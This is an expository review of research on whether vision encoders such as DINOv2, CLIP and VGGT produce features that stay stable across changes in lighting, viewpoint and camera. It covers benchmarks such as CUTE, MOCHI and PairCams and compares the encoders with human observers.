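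DINOv2's result is good evidence for relative invariance to lighting, but it supports only a modest claim. Even in a studio with a single object in view, more than one query in six returns the wrong object. The four lighting settings also cover a narrow range, since CUTE's studio photographs include no coloured lamps, dappled shade or direct sunlight.

### Why the pose scores are so high

All three encoders score at least 97% in the pose test, but the test only requires them to match an object across small turns. The candidates include the photographs taken 15 degrees to either side of the query on the turntable, so an encoder can succeed even if it cannot match the front of a mug to its back.

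Recall@1 doesn't measure errors further down the ranking. DINOv2's mAP is 85.2%, compared with about 53% for a random order, so photographs of the other object often come before the more distant views of the right one. Its ARI is only 0.56. DINO has the same recall@1 as DINOv2, but a lower mAP (81.8%) and ARI (0.47).

The pose test still shows relative invariance to small changes of viewpoint. The candidates include a very similar object in the same pose as the query, but the query's features are usually closer to those of the same object turned by 15 degrees.

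Close neighbours affect CUTE's overall test in the same way. When Kotar and colleagues searched all 200 photographs of a pair at once, DINO's recall@1 was 93.5%, compared with 3.8% in the everyday places. Studio photographs make up 96% of the collection, and nearly all of them have a close neighbour. But DINO's ARI was only 0.02, so its features hardly divided the photographs by object.

The close neighbours also explain why lighting seems harder than pose in CUTE. Each change of lamp is large, so the lighting test has no change as small as a 15-degree turn. *CLOVER* (2024) compared the two conditions for outdoor objects, using easy and difficult changes of viewpoint, and found that viewpoint was harder for every method. The order of difficulty depends on the size of each change, so these encoders are not generally more robust to pose than to light.

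### Newer encoders and photographs from the street

CUTE has other limits. Each photograph shows a single object with nothing in front of it. The turntable never tips an object over. The everyday pictures come from four devices and a limited set of locations. The published results cover only encoders from 2023 or earlier.

*Which Dwarf Is This?* tests newer encoders on 1,691 public photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland, many of them made in series that share one style. The photographs come from 122 people, and nobody controlled the light, the viewpoint or the distance. Each photograph is used as a query to search all the others. DINOv3 returns the right statue for 94.4% of queries, and C-RADIOv3, the best of the thirteen encoders tested, does so for 94.7%.

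One person's photographs of a statue often come from a single visit, with the same weather and camera. A second version of the test therefore removes all other photographs by the person who took the query photograph. This also leaves fewer photographs of the right statue, so a control removes the same number at random. The last column of the table below gives the loss beyond that in the control.

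| Encoder | Recall@1, all queries | Recall@1, new photographer | Points lost beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 81.8% | 2.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 75.0% | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 54.1% | 13.2 |

The second column covers only the 1,157 queries that still have a right answer. DINOv3's loss of 1.7 points could be due to chance. This suggests that DINOv3 relies little on whatever one photographer's pictures have in common, while the older CLIP relies on it heavily. The number of reference photographs has a larger effect than either of these. In the new-photographer test, DINOv2 finds the right statue 60.4% of the time when only one photograph of it remains, and 92.2% of the time when at least six do.

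The gap between DINOv3's 94.4% on the dwarves and DINOv2's 47.3% in CUTE comes mostly from the difference between the tests, since DINOv2 itself scores 93.1% on the dwarves. It doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. A statue stays in place, so its photographs usually share a wall or a pavement, and the background helps to identify it. In CUTE's everyday test, the background favours the wrong object. The dwarf photographs come closest to CUTE's design when two statues share a plinth, and DINOv3 confuses one such pair more often than any other. Such pairs still account for only a minority of errors. Other errors involve photographs in which the statue is small in a large scene, which fits what Meivar and colleagues found about framing.

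### Camera angles in MVImgNet

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* measures the effect of larger changes in camera angle. It uses MVImgNet, a collection of 6.5 million frames that show objects from many directions. The researchers chose 15 categories, such as sofas, toilets and toy cows, and sorted the frames into seven angles from 0 to 90 degrees.

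The researchers store the feature vectors of patches from some of the angles, each labelled with its category or as background. They then take a frame from an angle that is not in the store and label each of its patches according to the 30 most similar stored patches. To score the labels, they divide the area where the predicted and true regions of each category overlap by the area that either region covers, then average over categories. This score is called the mean intersection over union, and its maximum is 1.

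In the easiest version, the store covers 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so no new frame is more than about 15 degrees from a stored angle. In the hardest version, it covers only 0 degrees.

| Encoder | Four stored angles | One stored angle | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
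| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

The researchers also looked for a "breaking point", an angle at which an encoder suddenly loses at least 10% of its initial score. Only TIPS, an image-text encoder, has one, at 30 degrees. The other encoders' scores fall gradually, most steeply over the first small turns.

DINOv3's patch features evidently remain useful when the camera moves a quarter of the way round an object. But the test measures segmentation into categories, not object identity. A patch from one sofa can match a patch from any other sofa and still count as correct, so an encoder that could not distinguish two sofas might get a perfect score. Conversely, SigLIP 2 has one of the two lowest scores in both columns here, yet it finds the right dwarf statue for 91.2% of queries.

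The angles are also less strict than they sound, because the researchers measure them from the first frame of each object. Zero degrees might be the front of one sofa and the side of another, so a side view of the first could closely match a "0-degree" picture of the second.

### Light and the newest encoders

Few recent tests with controlled lighting measure object identity. *DiffSim* (2024) used CUTE again, but compared only photographs taken in the same light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) took 192,000 photographs under six lighting settings using real lamps, with many combinations of camera settings, and measured how often classifiers named the right category.

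*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that those photographs were of printed pictures. An earlier version of the collection used pictures on a monitor, which gives off its own light, and had only two lighting settings. Prints are more realistic, but they are flat. Moving a lamp across a printed picture of a mug changes its brightness and perhaps adds glare, but doesn't change the shading and shadows in the picture. Those would change on a real mug, which makes it a harder case.

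*Φeat* (2025) compares DINOv2 and DINOv3 on materials. It measures how often an encoder's predictions disagree between two versions of the same digital asset. When the lighting differed, DINOv2's predictions disagreed in 28% of comparisons and DINOv3's in 24%. When the shape differed, the figures were 44% and 37%. DINOv3 was somewhat more stable in both cases, and lighting again affected predictions less than shape did. However, a stable material prediction would not distinguish between two objects made of the same material, such as two steel forks.

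Reports of high similarity across lighting are easier to find, but they need careful interpretation. In *PI-Light*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method for relighting pictures. They chose DINOv2 features to check that the scene itself stayed the same, because they found these features largely invariant to lighting. In their example, pictures of one scene in different light have cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97, while a degraded version of the scene has a similarity of 0.90 to a picture in the same light.

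That comparison supports their purpose, since the features changed more with the damage than with the light. But its four pictures all show the same scene, so it gives no baseline from a different object to compare with the 0.97.

Tiny differences in similarity can decide a real search. In one example from *Which Dwarf Is This?*, three groups of dwarves from the same series are candidate matches for a query, and DINOv2 picks the right group by a difference in the third decimal place. This is the narrowest margin among the correct results for that series, so most searches have a wider one.

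## Traces of the camera and of image processing

A person would notice most of the changes discussed so far, such as a new background or a lamp on the other side. Cameras and image-processing software also leave marks that people hardly see, and feature vectors can record them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested whether the features of 47 encoders (24 image-text, 11 supervised and 12 self-supervised) reveal how a picture was taken and processed, and whether this information affects which pictures are close together in feature space.

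### Compression, sharpening and resizing

Software can reprocess any photograph, so Ramos and colleagues used two standard collections, ImageNet and iNaturalist. They saved each training picture with one of six JPEG compression settings, chosen at random so that the setting was unrelated to the subject. They trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the frozen feature vector, then repeated the test with three strengths of sharpening, three sizes, and four methods of interpolation (formulas for computing the pixels of a resized picture).

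On ImageNet, the probe identified compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy from the features of several image-text encoders, where guessing would give 17%, 33% and 33%. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders. People would probably notice at least the strongest sharpening, which makes fine detail four times as strong.

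Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, ran a similar test with 30 visible changes, including noise, blur, added icons and artistic styles. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to identify the change, or recognise an unaltered picture, from frozen features. It was 93% to 98% accurate for all six encoders, compared with 3% for guessing.

The lowest score came from SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder trained to produce similar features for altered copies of a picture. Its features are insensitive to some colour changes, and 45% of the pictures with a shifted hue were classified as unaltered. But blur was about as easy to detect as with the other encoders, although SimCLR's training also includes blurred copies. A linear probe correctly identified the change in 72% of pictures using SimCLR's last layer, and in 88% using the layer before it, which is the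 one people normally use.

Rashtchian and colleagues also tested whether information about the change interferes with recognising the subject. They compared a network that predicted only the ImageNet class with one that predicted both the class and the change. With CLIP's features, the first was right for 84.6% of unaltered pictures and the second for 84.4%. They conclude that these encoders' robustness does not come from invariance. However, they tested trained networks, so the result may not apply to searches that compare features by distance.

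Ramos and colleagues tested distances by classifying each picture from its nearest neighbours. In one example, using an image-text ConvNeXt, four of the ten pictures nearest the query had the right class when every picture had the same compression. That number rose to eight when only the pictures of the right class shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only the pictures of other classes shared it. Across the encoders, compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

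These arrangements are extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, because the experimenter must know the right answer to choose the processing. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal, so the traces do little harm to category recognition in an ordinary mixed collection. Accuracy also fell only slightly when all the candidates were processed one way and the query another. Many robustness tests use this arrangement, so they would miss the effect.

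### Identifying the camera

Software cannot change which camera took a photograph, so the researchers needed photographs that came with a record of the camera used. They collected 356,459 from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taking at most ten per photographer per month. The files record the camera's make and model, and settings such as exposure time and aperture (the size of the lens opening).

A probe trained on such pictures might recognise the subject instead of the camera. *FlickrExif*, the description that Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues published with the collection, gives the example of night scenes, which may correlate with a high ISO, a setting that makes the sensor more sensitive to light. A probe could then predict the ISO just by recognising that a scene is dark.

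To guard against this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, which leaves a strip about three pixels wide around the edge of a picture 224 pixels square. Encoders can no longer identify the subject from this strip, but it still contains traces of the camera because noise, sharpening and compression affect the whole picture. The strip may also show that the scene is dark or has sky along the top, so the mask probably doesn't remove every clue to the subject.

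They also kept each photographer's pictures entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise one person's usual places and subjects, and infer the camera from them.

Even with the mask, the probe identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy for every image-text encoder, compared with 11.11% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 25% for many of these encoders and 30% for some, while no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. This is good evidence against strict invariance to the camera, though the probe was wrong about most pictures. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the subject provides clues.

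These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the version presented at a conference in 2025, Ramos and colleagues reported that self-supervised encoders and SigLIP revealed much less about the camera than most other image-text encoders. They had masked each picture before cropping it. The mask left only the edges visible, but many encoders shrink a picture to slightly more than the size they need and then cut off the edges. The researchers now crop each picture before masking it.

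After the correction, the gaps between families of encoders are smaller than in the conference version, and self-supervised encoders give the best results for some camera settings. The cropping probably contributed to the earlier impression that self-supervised encoders retain hardly any information about the camera.

A probe can detect a trace that is too faint to affect a search, so the researchers also counted how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional).

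| Encoder | Neighbours from the same type of camera |
|---|---|
| CLIP (large, image-text) | 70.0% |
| SigLIP (image-text) | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt (supervised) | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 54.1% |
| ViT (supervised) | 53.1% |

The baseline is 50% if the two types of camera are equally common, as they were in the probe's test. It is unlikely to be much higher here, since the supervised ViT scores only 53.1%. But the pictures were not masked in this test, so neighbours may share a subject. If people tend to photograph meals with phones and birds with larger cameras, such neighbours will often come from the same type of camera. The 70.0% alone is therefore weak evidence that the camera itself affects distances.

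### The same scene with two cameras

A stronger test needs photographs that differ only in the camera. The researchers took 730 pairs of photographs, called PairCams. Each pair shows one object or scene from the same angle and under the same conditions, photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, generally released between 2004 and 2014. Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, and no flash.

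The test uses one photograph of a pair as the query, and the search should return the other from among photographs of different scenes. In the easier version, these distractors come from the same type of camera as the right answer. In the harder version, they come from the same type as the query, so a search with a phone picture of a mug, for example, has to find the older camera's picture of that mug among phone pictures of other things.

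The similarity between the query and the right answer is the same in both versions. Since every scene has a picture from each type of camera, the distractors can show the same scenes in both versions too. Any change in recall@1 must then come from the distractors' cameras.

Ramos and colleagues found that every encoder did worse in the harder version. An encoder with near-perfect recall@1 in the easier version could fall below 0.85 in the harder one. Image-text encoders had the largest drops and self-supervised encoders the smallest.

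At a recall@1 below 0.85, more than 15% of searches rank a different scene from the same type of camera above the same scene from the other type. In those searches, changing the camera changes the features more than changing the scene does, so relative invariance fails. It may still hold on average, since most searches return the right picture.

The probe alone could not have established this, as an invented example shows. Suppose each scene's feature vector is 1 unit from its nearest rival's, and changing the camera shifts every vector by a fixed distance at right angles to the differences between scenes.

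| Shift due to the camera | Probe's accuracy for the camera | Recall@1, easier version | Recall@1, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 units | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The probe identifies the camera perfectly in both rows, because any consistent shift is enough, and this rules out strict invariance. With a shift of 0.1, the right answer is still always nearest, so relative invariance holds. With a shift of 1.2, the right answer is 1.2 units from the query, and a distractor from the query's own camera is nearer, at 1 unit. A distractor from the other camera is about 1.6 units away, so this failure doesn't appear in the easier version.

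We cannot tell from the real test which difference between the cameras matters. Phones and older cameras can differ in noise, sharpness, colour processing and the exact framing of a scene. Two recent phones would probably differ less. But nobody chose the distractors to resemble the query, and with more similar distractors, a smaller camera effect could be enough to cause errors.

### Why encoders record the camera

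Ramos and colleagues suspected that image-text encoders retain these traces because their training rarely alters the pictures much. To test this, they trained an image-text encoder with and without the random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur used for DINOv2. They ran the comparison from scratch and from an existing model. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on classification. Traces of the camera also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

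The lack of strong alterations in training can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is also trained without them, yet its features reveal less about JPEG compression than those of some other image-text encoders. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points to the training data. For instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, so traces of the lens help an encoder match a picture to its caption. This agrees with the information-theoretic argument that training doesn't push an encoder to discard information that helps with the task.

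They tested the explanation by creating such links. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how many pictures were compressed with their class's setting. The rest got a random one. When all the settings were random, a probe could barely identify the compression from the trained network's features. As more pictures used their class's setting, probes became better at identifying the compression, and also resizing, the camera's make and its aperture. The network had apparently become more sensitive to pixel-level traces in general.

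Stojnić and colleagues then trained image-text encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The sets differed in how strongly the caption's topic correlated with the camera and its settings. A stronger correlation consistently widened the gap between the two versions of the PairCams test, and a weaker one usually narrowed it. This is better evidence about the cause than comparisons between existing encoders, which differ in many ways at once.

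Stojnić and colleagues attribute the remaining traces in self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, to training that matches crops from the same photograph.

The traces can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. For a ResNet-50, adding colour changes, greyscale and blur to the training cut the gap in PairCams recall@1 from 3.5 to 1.6 percentage points and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. Adding a specially trained linear layer to the finished network instead cut the gap to 2.3 points.

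### Large changes in exposure

A photographer's choice of camera settings can also change a picture drastically. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They took 202,000 photographs of them with the ceiling lamps on or off, varying the ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-ES. Its successor is the collection of printed pictures under six lighting settings described in the previous section.

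The table shows the accuracy on the two test sets of classifiers based on various encoders. OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP. "Manual" is the average accuracy over 27 fixed combinations of camera settings.

| Encoder | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
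| OpenCLIP (huge) | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2 (giant) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

Some of the low scores for manual settings occur because the photograph is so dark or so bright that it loses essential detail, not because the features lack invariance. With the best settings for the screen, DINOv2 reached 94.2%, almost the same as on the original pictures, so taking a photograph of a photograph is not a serious problem in itself.

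In the screen test, the lamps mattered less than the camera settings. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, depending on the network, and by up to 18.2 points with fixed settings. Because the screen emits its own light, these figures probably underestimate the lamps' effect on ordinary objects.

ImageNet-ES also shows that altering pictures by computer does not fully replace real variation in cameras. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with basic digital alterations, and it reached 50.4% accuracy on the screen photographs. Adding more aggressive alterations raised accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the screen photographs to 49.1%. In a separate comparison without digital changes to colour, replacing half of the training pictures with screen photographs raised accuracy on new screen photographs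 from 49.6% to 55.8%.

The best exposure for a classifier is not always one that suits people. In their 2025 study of printed pictures, Baek and colleagues developed a method that photographs a scene with several camera settings and keeps the picture that the classifier labels with the most confidence. Under three of the lighting conditions, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 64% to 67% of the pictures chosen this way, compared with 20% to 49% of those taken with automatic exposure or with camera settings chosen to look good to people. Some of the pictures the method chose were so dark or bright that people might struggle to make out the details.

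## Comparisons with human observers

An encoder can fail to match two photographs of an object because the photographs lack the necessary evidence, as when the stars on both mugs face away from the camera. Testing people on the same pictures helps distinguish this from a fault in the features. If people can tell which pictures show the same object, the pictures must contain enough evidence.

### The odd-one-out task

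In an odd-one-out task, an observer sees three images. Two show the same object from different viewpoints, and the other shows a similar but different object. The observer has to pick the image that shows the different object. The task doesn't require naming the objects, so they can be shapes that no one has seen before.

To run the test on an encoder, researchers compute a feature vector for each image separately and measure the similarity s of each pair. The encoder's answer is the image with the lowest average similarity to the other two. With three images, this is always the one left out of the most similar pair, so the answer is right exactly when

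s(A, A′) > s(A, B) and s(A, A′) > s(A′, B)

Suppose A and A′ are the blue-star mug on the desk and on the lawn, and B is the green-star mug on the desk. With the similarities invented earlier, the two desk pictures are the most similar pair, so the answer would be the blue-star mug on the lawn, which is wrong. Each trial therefore tests relative rather than strict invariance on three pictures.

### People and encoders on MOCHI

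*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a collection of over 2,000 image triplets on which more than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Some triplets show everyday objects or invented figures called greebles, in colour on a white background. Others show grey animals, chairs, planes and faces on unrelated backgrounds. The rest are renderings of computer-generated abstract shapes or untextured everyday objects on plain grey.

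MOCHI is therefore mainly a test of shape and viewpoint. Most of its objects lack the colours and markings that would identify a real mug. Backgrounds matter less than in CUTE's everyday photographs, because in most triplets all three images have the same plain background.

Some people picked the odd image out of three, where a guess is right 33% of the time. Others chose which of two images matched a sample, where a guess is right 50% of the time. To combine the results, Bonnen and colleagues put them on a common scale:

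score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0% and a perfect record scores 100%. A score of 78% means about 85% correct answers with three choices, or 89% with two.

| Observer | Score on MOCHI |
|---|---|
| People | 78% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 44% |
| DINOv2-Large | 40% |
| DINOv2-Base | 33% |
| CLIP, three sizes | 23% to 33% |
| MAE, three sizes | −6% to −4% |

DINOv2-Giant's score is equivalent to answering about 63% of triplets correctly. It is about 13 times the size of DINOv2-Base but scores only 11 points higher, so enlarging the encoder further seems an inefficient way to reach human performance.

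Bonnen and colleagues scored the encoders with a trained linear classifier that classifies two images as showing the same object or different ones. It did better than all twelve distance measures they tried, including cosine distance. Its input is the difference between the two images' feature vectors, labelled "same" or "different" for training. For each triplet, they trained the classifier on other triplets of the same kind, such as pictures of planes, then tested it on the held-out triplet. They repeated this 100 times with different training triplets and averaged the results.

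This readout can learn which differences between vectors matter for planes, so it could use a factorised code that raw distances would not reveal. The 44% is therefore closer to a probe's result than to that of a search engine that compares the vectors directly.

DINOv2 does nearly as well as people on animals and planes, and on objects that clearly differ. On similar everyday objects and the most similar abstract shapes, it falls to chance, while people still do fairly well. CUTE's retrieval scores also depended heavily on how similar the objects were.

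MAE's chance-level score is weaker evidence because Bonnen and colleagues used its class token instead of averaging its patch vectors. They acknowledge that their methods may suit DINOv2 better than MAE.

A simpler test without any trained readout gives a similar gap. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, asked 200 people which of two rendered objects from the same category matched a sample seen from another direction. People were right 89% of the time. Four DINOv2 models averaged 73% when cosine similarity was used to choose the match, and guessing would give 50%. On MOCHI's scale, these results are 78% and 46%. MOCHI includes pictures from earlier work by O'Connell and colleagues, so the two tests are not fully independent.

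### Four images and a damaged brain region

An older version of the task uses four images, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Kotar and colleagues ran encoders on pictures from this test and took the image whose vector lay farthest from the others as the answer. Earlier researchers had given the test to people with and without damage to the medial temporal lobe, a brain region best known for its role in memory. The table gives accuracy without the adjustment for chance.

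| Observer | Familiar, similar | Unfamiliar, similar | Familiar, dissimilar | Unfamiliar, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 18% | 90% | 72% |
| DINOv2 | 42% | 32% | 91% | 74% |
| People with the damage | 50% | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| People without it | 90% | 80% | 95% | 98% |

With similar objects, DINOv2 does much worse than people without brain damage and about as well as people with it. Kotar and colleagues also tested a version that averages DINOv2's patch vectors over the object, and note that it scored higher than the people with brain damage on unfamiliar, similar objects (27% against 20%). Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence that this version does better.

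Networks and patients also resemble each other on other tests. *Perception and memory in the medial temporal lobe* (Barense and Lee, 2021) describes a reanalysis of 30 published odd-one-out experiments. In 14 of them, a convolutional network did about as well as possible, so those experiments could not show what the damaged region contributes to perception. In another 14, the network did poorly, and the worse it did, the worse the patients did. People without the damage outperformed the network on these experiments.

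The damaged region in that reanalysis was the perirhinal cortex, which receives the output of the main visual pathway for recognising objects. One interpretation is that this pathway alone gives people about as much information as a network's features do, and that the perirhinal cortex adds to it. Studies of monkeys with surgical damage have seemed to conflict with the human results. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, Bonnen, Eldridge and Davachi (2023) use a network to estimate how demanding each experiment was, and argue that the results do not actually conflict.

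### What people can do at a glance

People also lose most of their advantage if they see the pictures only briefly. In *Algorithmic and architectural constraints on human 3D visual inferences*, Bonnen, Wagner and Yamins (2024) showed people an object for a tenth of a second, covered it with visual noise, and then asked which of two images contained it. People were about as accurate as a linear classifier applied to recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex. In an odd-one-out task with the same pictures and no such time limit, people beat the classifier by about 24 points. People were also about as accurate as a convolutional network after a glance, and more accurate after a longer look.

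The two tasks differ in viewing time, but the first also requires people to remember the object. The researchers therefore gave another group the first task with unlimited viewing time, and this group also did better than those who had only a glance.

Eye movements seem to explain part of the benefit. In another experiment, people could study each object for as long as they liked but had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. They did significantly worse than people who could move their eyes. We see fine detail only at the centre of our gaze, so comparing two similar objects may require looking at several parts in turn.

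*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, by Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), gives further evidence that time matters, using a different task. People and networks chose between two names for an object in an odd position, such as upside down. With unlimited time, people were 98.9% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the best of five vision networks. When people saw the object for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to around the networks' level.

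Another network had already misidentified the objects in about half of these odd positions, which puts networks at a disadvantage. On the other half, people were still nearly perfect, while the best of the five networks reached 82%. Also, naming an object tests whether the observer recognizes its category, not whether they can tell that two pictures show the same individual object.

The accuracies are consistent with the brain's first impression of an object being about as variable as a network's feature vector. They do not establish this, because equal accuracy can come from different features, and Ollikka and colleagues found that people who had only a glance made different mistakes from the networks. The safer conclusion is that people's high scores on MOCHI do not show that the brain computes an invariant code from a single look.

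### A network that matches people

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that VGGT is the first network to match people on these tasks. VGGT takes several photographs of a scene and predicts where each camera was and how far away the surface at each pixel is. DINOv2-Large first turns each photograph into patch vectors, and 24 further layers can then relate patches across photographs. VGGT learned from many views of natural scenes, with no training on the odd-one-out task.

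VGGT's output does not include a judgement of whether two objects are the same, so the researchers used its confidence in its own depth predictions. During training, VGGT predicts a depth and a confidence c for every pixel. If e is the error in the depth, the loss for a pixel is, in simplified form,

loss = c·e − α log c

where α is a constant. High confidence makes errors more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives e − α/c = 0, so the best choice is c = α/e. If VGGT can halve its expected error, it should double its confidence.

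Two views of the same object contain matching points, which help to determine depth. Views of different objects have fewer genuine matches, so confidence in the depth estimates should be lower. Bonnen and colleagues run VGGT on each of the three pairs in a triplet and average the confidence over the pixels. They again choose the image left out of the highest-scoring pair.

| Observer | Score, averaged over 21 conditions |
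|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people is not statistically significant. The difference between VGGT and DINOv2-Large, its own image encoder, is enormous.

The 28.5% for DINOv2 is for DINOv2-Large with plain cosine similarity, whereas the 44% in the original MOCHI study is for the larger DINOv2-Giant with the trained readout. DINOv2-Large scored 40% with the trained readout, so model size explains about 4 of the 15.5 points between the two figures, and the readout probably explains most of the rest. The 2026 study also averages over conditions instead of individual triplets, which may contribute a little. Even against the 40%, VGGT would be ahead by 43 points.

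The researchers tried four networks of this type, and only VGGT reached human level. The other three, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, also learn from several views of a scene, so this kind of training does not guarantee human-level performance. Choosing the best of four on the same test may slightly overstate VGGT's performance, but not nearly enough to explain its lead over DINOv2.

### The layer at which the answer appears

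Bonnen and colleagues also looked for where in VGGT the right answer emerges. At each of the 24 layers, they compared the patch vectors of the paired images by cosine similarity and picked the odd image out. The "solution layer" is the first layer at which the choice is right and stays right in all later layers.

People took longer on triplets that VGGT solved at a later layer. Their average response time rose from about 3.2 seconds for the triplets solved earliest to about 4.2 seconds for the slowest group. People were also more accurate when VGGT was more confident, with accuracy rising from 63.0% on the triplets where its confidence separated the pairs least to 92.5% where it separated them most.

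These links could arise simply because some triplets are hard for any observer. The researchers make this point about response times, and add that VGGT processes the images in a single pass, with nothing like a person's eye movements. The match in accuracy therefore doesn't show that VGGT and people solve the task in the same way.

### Joint comparison and separate feature vectors

In VGGT's later layers, the features of A and A′ become more alike while those of A and B become less alike. This might seem to show that VGGT has learned features that are invariant to viewpoint. However, it computes these features with both images available, so the features of A can change when its partner changes from A′ to B. The conjecture concerns a function f that gives each photograph its own vector. The two kinds of comparison can be written as

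separate: score = s(f(x), f(y))

joint: score = g(x, y)

where x and y are photographs. If f were strictly invariant, a separate comparison would always recognise two photographs of one object, but a good joint comparison needs no such f. VGGT's 83.0% therefore shows that a network can judge whether two pictures show the same object, without showing that either picture's feature vector is invariant.

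Comparing two photographs jointly has an advantage when their views overlap only partly. If one photograph shows a mug's handle and star, and another shows its handle and plain side, a joint comparison can focus on the handle. A feature vector computed separately for the first photograph has to summarise it without any information about which parts the second shows.

VGGT seems to match parts of an object across images. Bonnen and colleagues chose points on one image of an object and traced which parts of a second image of it VGGT drew on. The first layer showed little pattern, but by layer 15 a point in one view was linked to the same part of the object in the other view, even though that part had moved. The researchers picked the points by hand and call the analysis qualitative, so it suggests how VGGT works but doesn't prove it. People in an odd-one-out task can do something similar, because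 they can look back and forth between the images.

The result also helps explain DINOv2's low score. Bonnen and colleagues describe VGGT's image encoder as frozen, meaning that VGGT's training left it unchanged. If so, DINOv2's patch vectors must already contain all the information VGGT uses about the objects, and the low score reflects how cosine similarity uses those vectors. But VGGT needs 24 further layers to use that information, so its success is much weaker evidence that identity is easy to read from the vectors than a linear probe's success would be.

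VGGT differs from DINOv2 in both its training and its use of joint comparison, so this experiment cannot separate their contributions. In *Evaluating the perceptual alignment between generative visual models and human observers*, Bonnen, Peterlinz and colleagues (2024) tested LRM, a network that builds a three-dimensional model from a single image. They applied it separately to each picture in the four-image test, then rendered each model from the other pictures' viewpoints for comparison. LRM failed on the same kinds of objects as DINOv2, so building a model of shape from each picture was not enough to succeed on those objects, at least with this network.

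However, separate vectors can do better with suitable training. O'Connell and colleagues trained networks to link different views of the same object. These came close to human accuracy on objects from the training categories, but performance on new categories remained a problem. *Incorporating foveal sampling and integration to model 3D shape inferences* (Fu, Bonnen and Darrell, 2025) describes a network that examines parts of one image in sequence and combines them into a single vector. On MOCHI's objects, it separated same-object pairs from different-object pairs more cleanly than its DINOv2-based component did alone. The network's results are preliminary and don't include accuracy figures, but they suggest that joint comparison may not be the only way to narrow the gap.

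A search engine needs far less computation with separate vectors than with VGGT's method. With separate vectors, a shop can encode a million stored photographs in advance, run the encoder once on each customer's picture, and then compare the vectors, which is quick. With VGGT's method, it would have to run the whole network on a million pairs for every search.

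## Experiments that change how the network is trained

Most comparisons between finished encoders, like the one between VGGT and DINOv2, cannot show which difference matters because the encoders differ in several ways at once. In *On the Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations for Multi-View Object Classification*, Torpey and Klein (2022) tested 15 networks on pictures warped to imitate a change of viewpoint and on real photographs taken from several directions. They concluded that self-supervised networks are more robust to new viewpoints than supervised ones, but the networks also differ in architecture. On warped pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a supervised transformer was the most accurate network at every strength of warping, and the best self-supervised network was also a transformer. They also cite an earlier study that reached the opposite conclusion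 using different networks and a different measure.

Changing one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed gives better evidence about causes. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong, 2025) did this with SimCLR, which normally learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph. The experiment replaced the copies with photographs of two different objects of the same class, such as two tow trucks in different places. The classes, number of pairs, network and training schedule stayed the same. A classifier trained on the frozen features reached 85.6% accuracy on STL-10, a dataset with ten categories, compared with 81.8% when the pairs were altered copies.

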